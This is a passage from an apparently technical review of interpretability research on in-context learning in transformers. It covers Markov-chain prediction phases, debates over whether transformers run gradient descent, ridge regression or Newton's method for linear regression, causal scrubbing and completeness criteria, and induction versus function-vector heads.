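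- **Two-point memorizing.** This predictor takes the same kind of average but weights each chain by how well it accounts for the transitions. If they clearly single out a chain that goes from 3 to 7 with probability 0.6, the answer is close to 0.6.

The added 1 and 10 represent the generalizing predictors' prior, under which every possible set of probabilities is equally likely before any data is seen. For the one-point version this is an approximation, because the exact prior has no known formula.

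Memorizing helps when the sequence comes from a training chain. With 128 chains, the two-point memorizing predictor nears its best performance after about 100 states, while the two-point generalizing predictor takes about 10,000 to perform comparably. But the memorizing predictors make wrong predictions for chains outside the training set.

The researchers trained networks on between 8 and 1,024 chains for a million steps each. At nearly every stage, the output was close to one of the four predictors. Gibson and colleagues call the corresponding regions of K and training time "phases". Every network began with one-point generalizing. With fewer than about 94 chains, it moved to one-point memorizing and then gradually to two-point memorizing. With more chains, it switched abruptly to two-point generalizing and could then predict chains outside its training set. In an intermediate range, the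 network later lost this ability and gradually moved to two-point memorizing.

### A circuit for each phase

To find out how the network produced each kind of prediction, the researchers divided it into 23 connections between components. They ablated one connection at a time, replacing the vector that passed along it with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections whose effect exceeded a set threshold and ablated the rest together. They then checked the result by adding or removing single connections, which led to a few corrections.

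| Phase | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | The first attention head averages the states so far, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. |
| One-point memorizing | The first attention head averages the states so far, and the two MLPs combine the average with the current state to retrieve stored probabilities. |
| Two-point generalizing | The first attention head adds the previous state to each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. |
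| Two-point memorizing | The first attention head adds the previous state to each position, and the first MLP encodes the pair. The second attention head averages these codes, and the second MLP turns the average and the current state into a prediction. |

The circuit for two-point generalizing is a form of induction head, a mechanism that also occurs in large language models. In the example, it looks up the three earlier 3s and finds 7, 7 and 2 after them.

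Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit for two-point memorizing as encoder, pool and decoder. In symbols,

φ = average of λ(s_{i−1}, s_i) over the sequence, and prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

Here λ is the code for a pair of neighbouring states, φ is the pooled vector, s_n is the current state and ψ is the decoder. If λ only added a vector for the earlier state to another for the later state, averaging would lose the information about transitions. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 1, 2, … and 1, 1, 2, 2, … contain equal numbers of 1s and 2s, so over a long stretch they would produce almost the same average. The code must therefore be nonlinear, and the first MLP makes it so.

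The pooled vector φ is a task vector, and the researchers could establish what it contains. When they copied φ from a run on one chain into a run on another, the network predicted from the first chain's table while still using the current state of the second sequence. Simple linear decoders trained on φ recovered the identity of the chain much better than the transition frequencies, so φ mostly records which training chain is likely. This fits the weights w_k in the memorizing formula. Hendel and colleagues had no such account for the task vectors they found in language models.

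### What linking the levels added

This network often generalizes, and comparing the ideal predictors is not enough to explain why. On training sequences, an ideal two-point memorizing predictor beats the two-point generalizing one however many chains there are, so a network that simply approached the best solution would always memorize. To explain the generalization, Gibson and colleagues had to look at how the circuits form.

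They propose that the circuits for one-point memorizing and two-point generalizing compete at the first threshold, near 94 chains. More chains slow down memorizing, but the induction circuit still forms after about the same number of steps. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains influence over the output, which weakens the training signal that would improve the other.

Two interventions support this. Cutting the learning rate of a key part of the induction circuit to a tenth roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which made memorizing easier to learn, raised the threshold about tenfold. Chance also plays a part. Of 64 networks with different random starting weights, all trained on 94 chains, some formed the induction circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

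Above the second threshold, near 7,000 chains, the network should no longer return to memorizing. The evidence for this threshold is less direct. The time before memorizing takes over grows steeply with K, and the researchers estimated the threshold by extrapolating from this growth. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the network memorizes, gives about 5,000.

They attribute the limit to capacity and tested this idea in a simplified model of the memorizing circuit. Removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the encoder barely changed it. Widening the task vector raised the threshold steeply. The network can apparently recognise more chains than it can store tables for. This explanation needs all three levels because it connects the size of particular components to a step in an algorithm, and that step to a change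 in which ideal predictor describes the output.

The stripped-down model also supports Marr's claim that the levels are only loosely coupled. When its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, and the training chains were diverse enough, it matched the two-point generalizing predictor without any induction circuit. Two algorithms can therefore produce the same predictor, so outputs alone would not have shown which algorithm was used. The same circuit layout can also serve two predictors, so a circuit diagram alone would not have shown whether the network was memorizing or generalizing.

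### How accurate the account must be

Marr's levels specify which questions an explanation should answer but not how accurate the answers must be, so an explanation can answer all of them and still be false. For example, in 1974 Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might carry out an algorithm for separating the colour of a surface from the lighting on it. By the time of *Vision*, Marr no longer believed the analysis was correct but still presented it as an example of the right style of explanation.

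The Markov chain study is much better supported, but it has the same gap. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. When they ablated everything except this circuit in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, it performed poorly, and recovering the performance took many more connections. The three-level description is the same for all three networks. Someone who requires only an answer at each level could accept it for all of them, but someone who requires the listed connections to reproduce the behaviour would accept it only for the network trained on 32 chains.

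The first threshold's dependence on how quickly circuits form in training has no obvious place among Marr's three levels, which describe a finished device. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, mention Poggio's proposal to add learning as another level, which would cover this case. The study's theory is also weakest here. Gibson and colleagues derived a formula from a simplified network for how the time needed to form the induction circuit grows with sequence length. The formula held in some less simplified networks but failed for networks that encode positions by rotation, as the study's main network does.

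Defenders of the levels reply that an inexact account can still be useful. Ku and colleagues argue that an ideal Bayesian model helps even when a system only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show what researchers need to explain at the other levels. At the first threshold, for example, the network's failure to memorise led the researchers to the competition between circuits. Hamrick and Mohamed more modestly treat the levels as a shared framework for debate, and welcome disagreement about what belongs at which level because it exposes hidden assumptions.

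This defence is convincing if the levels are meant to guide research. If they are meant to be a standard of adequacy, they still need a measure of error and a limit on how much error to accept. Without these, a defender can assign any mismatch to another level, and no result would count as a failure.

### Whether there is an algorithm to find

The cash register in Marr's example is easier to explain because engineers designed it to follow an algorithm. Nobody designed the procedure inside a trained network, and there may be no simple description at a level between the ideal solution and the weights. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They also note that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that every aspect of behaviour has a functional explanation.

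Even the small Markov network does not always match a single predictor. It moves gradually from one-point to two-point memorizing, so for part of its training neither predictor describes it exactly. With more than about 256 chains, it memorizes only some of them and does no better than the generalizing predictor on the rest. A weighted mixture of predictors might describe these cases, but a mixture with enough adjustable weights could also fit many networks that do not work that way. One of any four predictors will always be nearest to the network's output, so the comparison is informative only because the output comes close to that predictor.

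A system that no one designed may still follow an algorithm. No engineer designed the brain, and Marr developed the levels to explain vision. Experiments can test whether a network follows an algorithm by checking whether its supposed steps can be changed separately. In the Markov network, a transplanted task vector produced clean predictions from another chain's table. There would be little reason to expect this if the network did not first identify the chain and then apply its table. The transplant also worked in the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the short list of connections had proved inadequate, so the description of the algorithm was more reliable there than the description of the circuit.

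The computational level may be harder to extend to language models. The formulas for the two predictors still apply in principle to the prompt that labels complaints "bar", but nobody can fill them in without a list of the training tasks and a description of the family they came from. Xie and colleagues built their artificial dataset partly because it is difficult to check whether a large body of real text contains a given task.

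## The dispute over which algorithm solves linear regression in context

Researchers can generate the data for linear regression themselves, as they can for the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues. There are also several known ways to solve linear regression, so researchers can ask which one a transformer uses.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed the set-up that most later work follows. For each prompt, they drew a random vector w and random input vectors x₁, x₂, …, all with 20 entries. They computed each output as y_i = w·x_i, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The prompt alternates inputs and outputs, and the network predicts each output from everything before it. With one entry instead of 20, this is the earlier task of multiplying by an unknown slope. The training outputs contained no noise, which the researchers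 added only in one of their tests.

They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 32 million of these prompts. Twenty demonstrations are enough to determine w, so least squares makes no error after that. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. It could not have done this by reusing a similar w from training, because even the best of the 32 million training vectors would have given an error of about 0.2.

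The transformer had therefore learned some general method. But "least squares" specifies only which w is best, and many procedures compute that w exactly or approximately.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take half the summed squared error as the quantity to reduce:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)², with gradient Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

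At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i. A step of size η against it gives w₁ = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a query x_q is

w₁·x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

An attention head can compute this sum because its score for each token is a dot product with a vector from the query's position. If each token holds both x_i and y_i, the head can use x_i·x_q as the score and y_i as the value, and multiply the result by η. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that do this. The only change needed to the standard transformer is to remove the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights positive and sum to 1, because x_i·x_q can be negative. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention.

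For the demonstrations (1, 1) and (2, 2), with η = 0.1 and a query of 3, the head computes 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. Least squares gives 3, so one step gets halfway there.

A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also subtracts its own predictions from the demonstrations' labels. The slope after the first step is 0.5, so the labels 1 and 2 become 0.5 and 1. Applying the same formula to these remainders adds 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6) = 0.75 to the prediction, for a total of 2.25. In this example, every further layer halves the remaining error.

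### A close match in one layer

To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts with ten demonstrations. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the η that worked best on average. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly identical predictions. Their predictions also changed in nearly the same way when the query changed, which for linear predictors means their w was nearly the same.

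The researchers recognised that different algorithms could still produce this agreement, so they ran three more tests:

- They averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, and the error stayed the same.
- They widened the range of the inputs, and the errors of the layer and of gradient descent rose together.
- They applied the trained layer repeatedly, with its steps damped, and its error fell just as it does in gradient descent.

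This is strong evidence because it concerns the weights as well as the outputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the result. It proves that for one layer of linear attention trained on linear regression, the weights with the lowest possible loss implement one step of gradient descent.

The match was looser in deeper networks. Trained networks with two or five layers had lower error than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant, GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. For five layers, the match required tuning ten numbers, two per layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error. Networks with the usual softmax also resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

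### Ridge regression, least squares and Newton's method

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared standard transformers with softmax attention to several candidate algorithms. It measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each algorithm's, then fitted a weight vector to the network's answers on many queries and compared it with the algorithm's own. On noiseless problems with eight-number inputs, a 16-layer transformer stayed within 0.01 of least squares for almost any number of demonstrations. One step of gradient descent and nearest-neighbour averaging fitted much less well. With fewer than eight demonstrations, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the network's answers agreed with the shortest, which least squares conventionally picks.

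When the researchers added noise to the training data, ridge regression fitted best. Ridge regression penalises large weights, and for a single slope it gives

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

The best-fitting λ was the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights, the value Bayesian inference prescribes. The closest algorithm also depended on the network's depth. On noiseless data, a one-layer transformer was closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. There may therefore be no single algorithm that transformers use for regression.

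Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deep transformers use something closer to Newton's method. Least squares multiplies Σ x_i y_i by the inverse of the matrix S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, and Newton's method repeatedly improves an estimate M of that inverse:

M ← 2M − MSM

In the toy example, S is 1 + 4 = 5 and its inverse is 0.2. If M starts at 0.1, the next three estimates are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.199.

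| Updates after the first prediction | Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | Newton's method, starting at M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.99 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each Newton update squares the fraction of the error that remains. From this starting point, k Newton updates give exactly the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps. Both methods approach the same answer, so they differ only in speed.

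Fu and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the transformer's predictions improved from layer to layer. They took a transformer like Garg's, fitted a separate output layer to each of its layers, and compared each layer's predictions with the successive steps of each algorithm. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and some made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. They also tested inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others. Such inputs slow gradient descent badly but have little effect on Newton's method, and they had little effect on the transformer.

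These results are strong evidence against deep transformers using plain gradient descent, but they do not establish that the transformers use Newton's method. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform about one Newton update per layer. The trained layers progressed three times as fast as that, so the proof does not describe how they work. Fu and colleagues also mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse.

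A proof that a transformer could run an algorithm does little to settle the dispute, because such proofs exist for so many algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues gave constructions for gradient descent and ridge regression, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives others for ridge regression and least squares.

### Failure on shifted inputs

Least squares works for inputs of any size or direction, but Garg and colleagues found early signs that their transformer did not. Tripling the inputs raised its error after 40 demonstrations from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Tripling the weight vector w raised it only to 0.028. The transformer passed other tests, such as one with inputs confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space.

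In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reversed the subspace test. They trained a transformer only on inputs from one ten-dimensional subspace, A, and then tested it on inputs from the subspace B at right angles to A. Every test prompt included demonstrations from B, which provided enough information for least squares to solve the task. The transformer did well in A and badly in B, and its error grew steadily as the researchers blended in more of B. Its errors also did not match those of least squares applied only to the part of the input that lay in A. Restricting w instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

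Other studies found the same brittleness. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers that had learned to fit polynomials failed abruptly under moderate shifts. Classical regression stayed exact, and methods that average over nearby examples got worse only gradually.

Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these transformers generalise. This is convincing for least squares, but for gradient descent it depends on the version. A fixed step size η suits inputs of a particular size, so gradient descent also fails when the inputs grow. In the toy example, doubling the inputs and labels to (2, 2) and (4, 4) makes one step with η = 0.1 predict 6 at a query of 3. But plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so it cannot explain a failure that depends on direction alone.

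Preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix P, could explain it. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best simple linear transformer takes one such step, with a P that reflects how the training inputs vary. Training only on A never tests what P does in B, so P could do anything there. Gradient descent therefore remains a possible explanation, but the explanation must now include P, which depends on the training data and can even depend on the length of the training prompts. Ott found that in a two-layer linear transformer with shared weights and two-number inputs, the best matrix only stretches or shrinks the gradient when prompts have fewer than 15 demonstrations, but also rotates it when they have 15 or more.

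Transformers also lack precision on familiar inputs. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the models' error levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. This is weaker evidence against a particular algorithm, since a network could run it with imprecise arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues found that transformers struggle to learn even simple multiplication precisely. Fu and colleagues suggest another reason for the imprecision. Once the error is tiny, training does little to make the later layers more exact.

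### From regression to language models

All these networks were trained only on numerical prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that similar mechanisms produce in-context learning in language models, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald said that the team did not really study the hypothesis in language models. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, complained that the 2022 paper's abstract had led its writer to expect an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples.

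Direct evidence from language models is conflicting. According to Fu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues concluded from experiments on language tasks that models learning in context behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while Shen and colleagues argued that real language models do not learn in context this way.

One reason for doubt is that the one-step construction sums over the demonstrations, so their order cannot affect its result. Several studies that Fu and colleagues cite found that order does change a language model's results. A more complicated form of gradient descent could depend on order.

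A second difficulty is that the construction needs each input and its label in the same token, while in text they are in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can overcome this. When it was given inputs and labels in separate tokens, its first layer appeared to merge each pair, and the whole network then matched one step of gradient descent.

The results may not hold even for ordinary transformers trained on regression. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that much of the theory concerns simplified architectures. The regression studies show that training can produce a general learning procedure, which Anwar and colleagues treated as one of two open possibilities. But these studies provide little evidence about which procedure a language model uses to label complaints "bar".

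### Telling algorithms apart

Agreement on a large number of prompts can be less informative than it seems. In the table below, the query is always 3.

| Demonstrations | One gradient step, η = 0.1 | Ridge regression, λ = 5 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (1, 1), (3, 3) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 2), (4, 4) | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |

All three methods multiply Σxy by some number. The gradient step uses 0.1, ridge regression uses 1/(Σx² + 5) and least squares uses 1/Σx². The gradient step and ridge regression agree whenever Σx² = 5, whatever the labels and the query, so prompts with the inputs 1 and 2 can't distinguish them, but a prompt with the inputs 1 and 3 can. The real experiments have a similar problem. Over a long prompt of random inputs from a fixed distribution, the matrix S is nearly the same each time, so methods that use S differently can give similar answers.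 This is why the tests with shifted inputs were so informative.

Researchers can also choose inputs to expose a difference. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) alters demonstrations to force a chosen wrong answer. If a transformer ran least squares, a prompt that made it give a wrong answer should make least squares give the same one. On prompts built to mislead transformers, least squares often gave quite different answers from the transformers, and the gap widened as the target answer became more unusual.

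Learning curves can distinguish methods that agree on average. When the labels are noisy, the error of least squares rises sharply as the number of demonstrations nears the number of unknowns, then falls again. A suitable ridge penalty prevents this peak. Garg's transformer, trained without noise, showed the same peak near 20 demonstrations when noise was added. In that respect it behaved like least squares rather than well-tuned ridge regression.

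Intermediate states offer more direct evidence. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a given quantity from a transformer's hidden vectors. The probes could recover Σ x_i y_i from about layer 7 and the least-squares w from about layer 12. A regression algorithm would compute them in this order, but gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Σ x_i y_i, so finding it doesn't help distinguish between them. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the transformer may not use it. The separate output layers that Fu and colleagues fitted have the same weakness.

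In very small networks, researchers can compare the trained weights with a specific construction. The least-squares slope Σxy/Σx² requires division, which linear attention cannot perform because it only multiplies and adds. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that divides using layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread. Some trained networks mainly used this method but also had another mechanism that improved the fit. Another training run of the same design may have divided differently, so networks with the same architecture and data may learn different algorithms. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), acknowledges that the trained transformer is not yet fully explained.

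For deep transformers, the evidence consists mostly of output comparisons and probes. Intervening on an intermediate value would be a sharper test. Suppose a network has reached a slope of 0.5 in the toy example and a researcher overwrites it with 0.9. Gradient descent continues from the altered value, so its next slope is 0.95. Newton's method recomputes the slope from M and Σxy, so its next slope is 0.75, the same as it would have been without the change. The intervention therefore distinguishes two methods whose first two predictions on this prompt are otherwise identical.

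## Causal completeness and the heads that carry in-context learning

Overwriting a regression network's slope partway through its calculation would test one step of a proposed algorithm. Causal completeness requires such a test for every part of an explanation. Supporters of this standard consider an explanation adequate when the parts it names, working as it describes, reproduce the behaviour and nothing outside them affects it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a black-box model's internal details.

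The case for the standard is that weaker evidence can mislead. Several regression algorithms matched a transformer's outputs, and probes found quantities that the transformer may never have used. A wrong explanation is less likely to pass an intervention test, because it will often incorrectly predict the intervention's effect.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned the standard into three measurable criteria. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompt contains no demonstrations, but the criteria apply to any behaviour. Their circuit consists of 26 of these heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the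 remaining name to the output.

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". F(M) is the average of this difference over many prompts for the whole model M, and F(C) is the same average when the researchers ablate every head outside the circuit C.

- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
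- It is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C, where ∖K means that the researchers ablate K as well.
- It is minimal if, for every head v in C, there is some K for which ablating v after K changes F(C∖K) substantially.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. Let F be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The circuit {A} is faithful, because F is 1 with or without B. But {A} is incomplete, because ablating A takes F to 0 in the circuit and leaves it at 1 in the full model, which still has B. The circuit {A, B} is complete, and it is also minimal, because ablating either head after the other takes F from 1 to 0.

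The 26-head circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent. Completeness was harder to establish, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it even though it was more obviously incomplete.

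The criteria do not specify how small a gap must be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces judgements about this with formal statistical tests of related criteria, and applies the tests to six published circuits.

### Testing what the parts do

Computing F(C) leaves the heads in C working normally, so it tests the list of heads but not the description of what each one does. Two stricter methods also test the description.

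Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test a hypothesis about how a network works. Researchers write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then replace each part's value with its value on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

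In one example, a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researchers can replace A's value with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace C's value with the one it has on any other input. They make all the swaps together, working back from the output. For the labelling prompt, if the hypothesis were that some head encodes only "this sentence is a complaint", they could replace that head's output with its output on any other complaint.

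Redwood Research argues that random swaps are also better than zeros or averages for testing whether a part is irrelevant. Setting a part to zero shows what a slightly different model would do. Swapping in a value from another input keeps the part's activity in its normal range and removes only its connection with the current answer.

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a network with swaps that should change the output in a predictable way. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Researchers run it on (4, 5, 6), save the activation that supposedly represents 9, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). The algorithm would now give 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too if the hypothesis is right. Gibson and colleagues ran this kind of test when they moved a task vector between Markov chains.

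Both methods have limits. Researchers must guess which part of the network corresponds to which step, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess can make them miss a real structure. Redwood Research concedes that scrubbing cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Scrubbing also takes a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* says scrubbing is often intractable for this reason.

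### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that one mechanism might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. It uses two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

1. The first head attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", it writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "cat".
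2. At the second "cat", the later head looks for a token whose stream records that "cat" came before it, and finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" to its own position, which makes "sat" a more likely continuation.

The later head, called the induction head, depends on what the first head wrote, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Weights are hard to trace in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On such a sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability of predicting it next.

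Exact copying could not label a new complaint, because it does not appear earlier in the prompt. The researchers suggested that induction heads in large models also do a fuzzy version of copying, matching similar items instead of identical ones. A fuzzy induction head could match the last complaint to earlier complaints and copy their label, "bar".

The evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. Early in training, every language model with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads and, at the same time, became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

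Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence for large models, and they described their overall case as preliminary and indirect. They rated the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strongly supported in small models without MLPs, but only moderately supported in large models.

Later, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model without MLPs. A simple hypothesis much like the three steps above explained only 35 per cent of the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, while a somewhat more general hypothesis explained 89 per cent. The researchers had found the right heads, but the standard description of how those heads work was too narrow even for this small model.

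### Function-vector heads

A second candidate is the group of heads that Todd and colleagues used to build function vectors. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and the largest was Llama 2 7B.

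They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens repeats. The function-vector score, which Todd and colleagues used to choose their heads, measures a head's effect on the probability of the correct answer. They classed the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads respectively.

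In seven models, the induction heads and function-vector heads had no members in common, and in the other five the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, while induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. An experimenter who ablates many heads of one kind will therefore also ablate some of the other.

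Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks, and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks they had not used for the function-vector scores. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads.

They then repeated the experiment, but when ablating induction heads they spared any that were in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds of head widened as models grew. In the smallest model, they had similar effects.

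The findings disagree with the 2022 result mainly because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, so a larger fall meant more in-context learning. They chose this measure because it covers everything a model gains from earlier text and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with demonstrations. When they also tried the loss measure, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the loss measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, though less clearly as models grew.

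This makes sense because the two measures test different abilities. The 500th token of a news story may be part of a surname that appeared in the first paragraph, and a head that copies repeated text will help predict it. When a prompt gives examples of opposites, the answer to the query usually isn't in the prompt, so the head can't copy it.

The study is strong evidence that models need function-vector heads for these tasks, but weaker evidence that the heads are a complete explanation. The researchers ablated at most a fifth of the heads, so they never tested whether function-vector heads could do the tasks without the rest. Adding function vectors to prompts with shuffled labels restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, but the whole network was running during that test. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in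 Transformers* that recovery under these conditions does not prove that the chosen heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

The comparison also slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on correct answers, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing removes only part of this advantage. If a head uses induction to help build a function vector, the choice to count it as a function-vector head in the exclusions also partly determines the result.

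The division is less clear when individual heads are tracked through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is an early step toward a more effective mechanism, but this does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, but this is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by ablating those with low induction scores.

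### Induction heads that a model does not rely on

A head can show a clear induction pattern without contributing much to the task. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, investigated this by trying to increase induction during training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on the same text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise presented 20 random tokens, then repeated them in the same order or in reverse. All models of a given size used the same amount of training compute.

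At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction appear in earlier layers and tended to spread it over slightly more heads. But the models did no better on standard benchmarks or on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. The researchers then ablated the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on Todd's tasks, with the change from ablating the same number of random heads in brackets.

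| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With copying in the same order | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With copying in reverse | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds of copying | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

The models trained on ordinary text depended most on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making it "load-bearing", that is, without making the model's performance depend on it. They suggest that the exercises created several heads that could replace one another.

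The conclusion is better supported for the smaller models than for the largest. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had both the strongest induction heads and the best scores on Todd's tasks, so the exercises had not strengthened the mechanism there. The exercises also displaced ordinary text, which may have hurt the models in other ways. Ablating random heads in the smallest model produced a gain of 17 per cent, which suggests that its scores are noisy.

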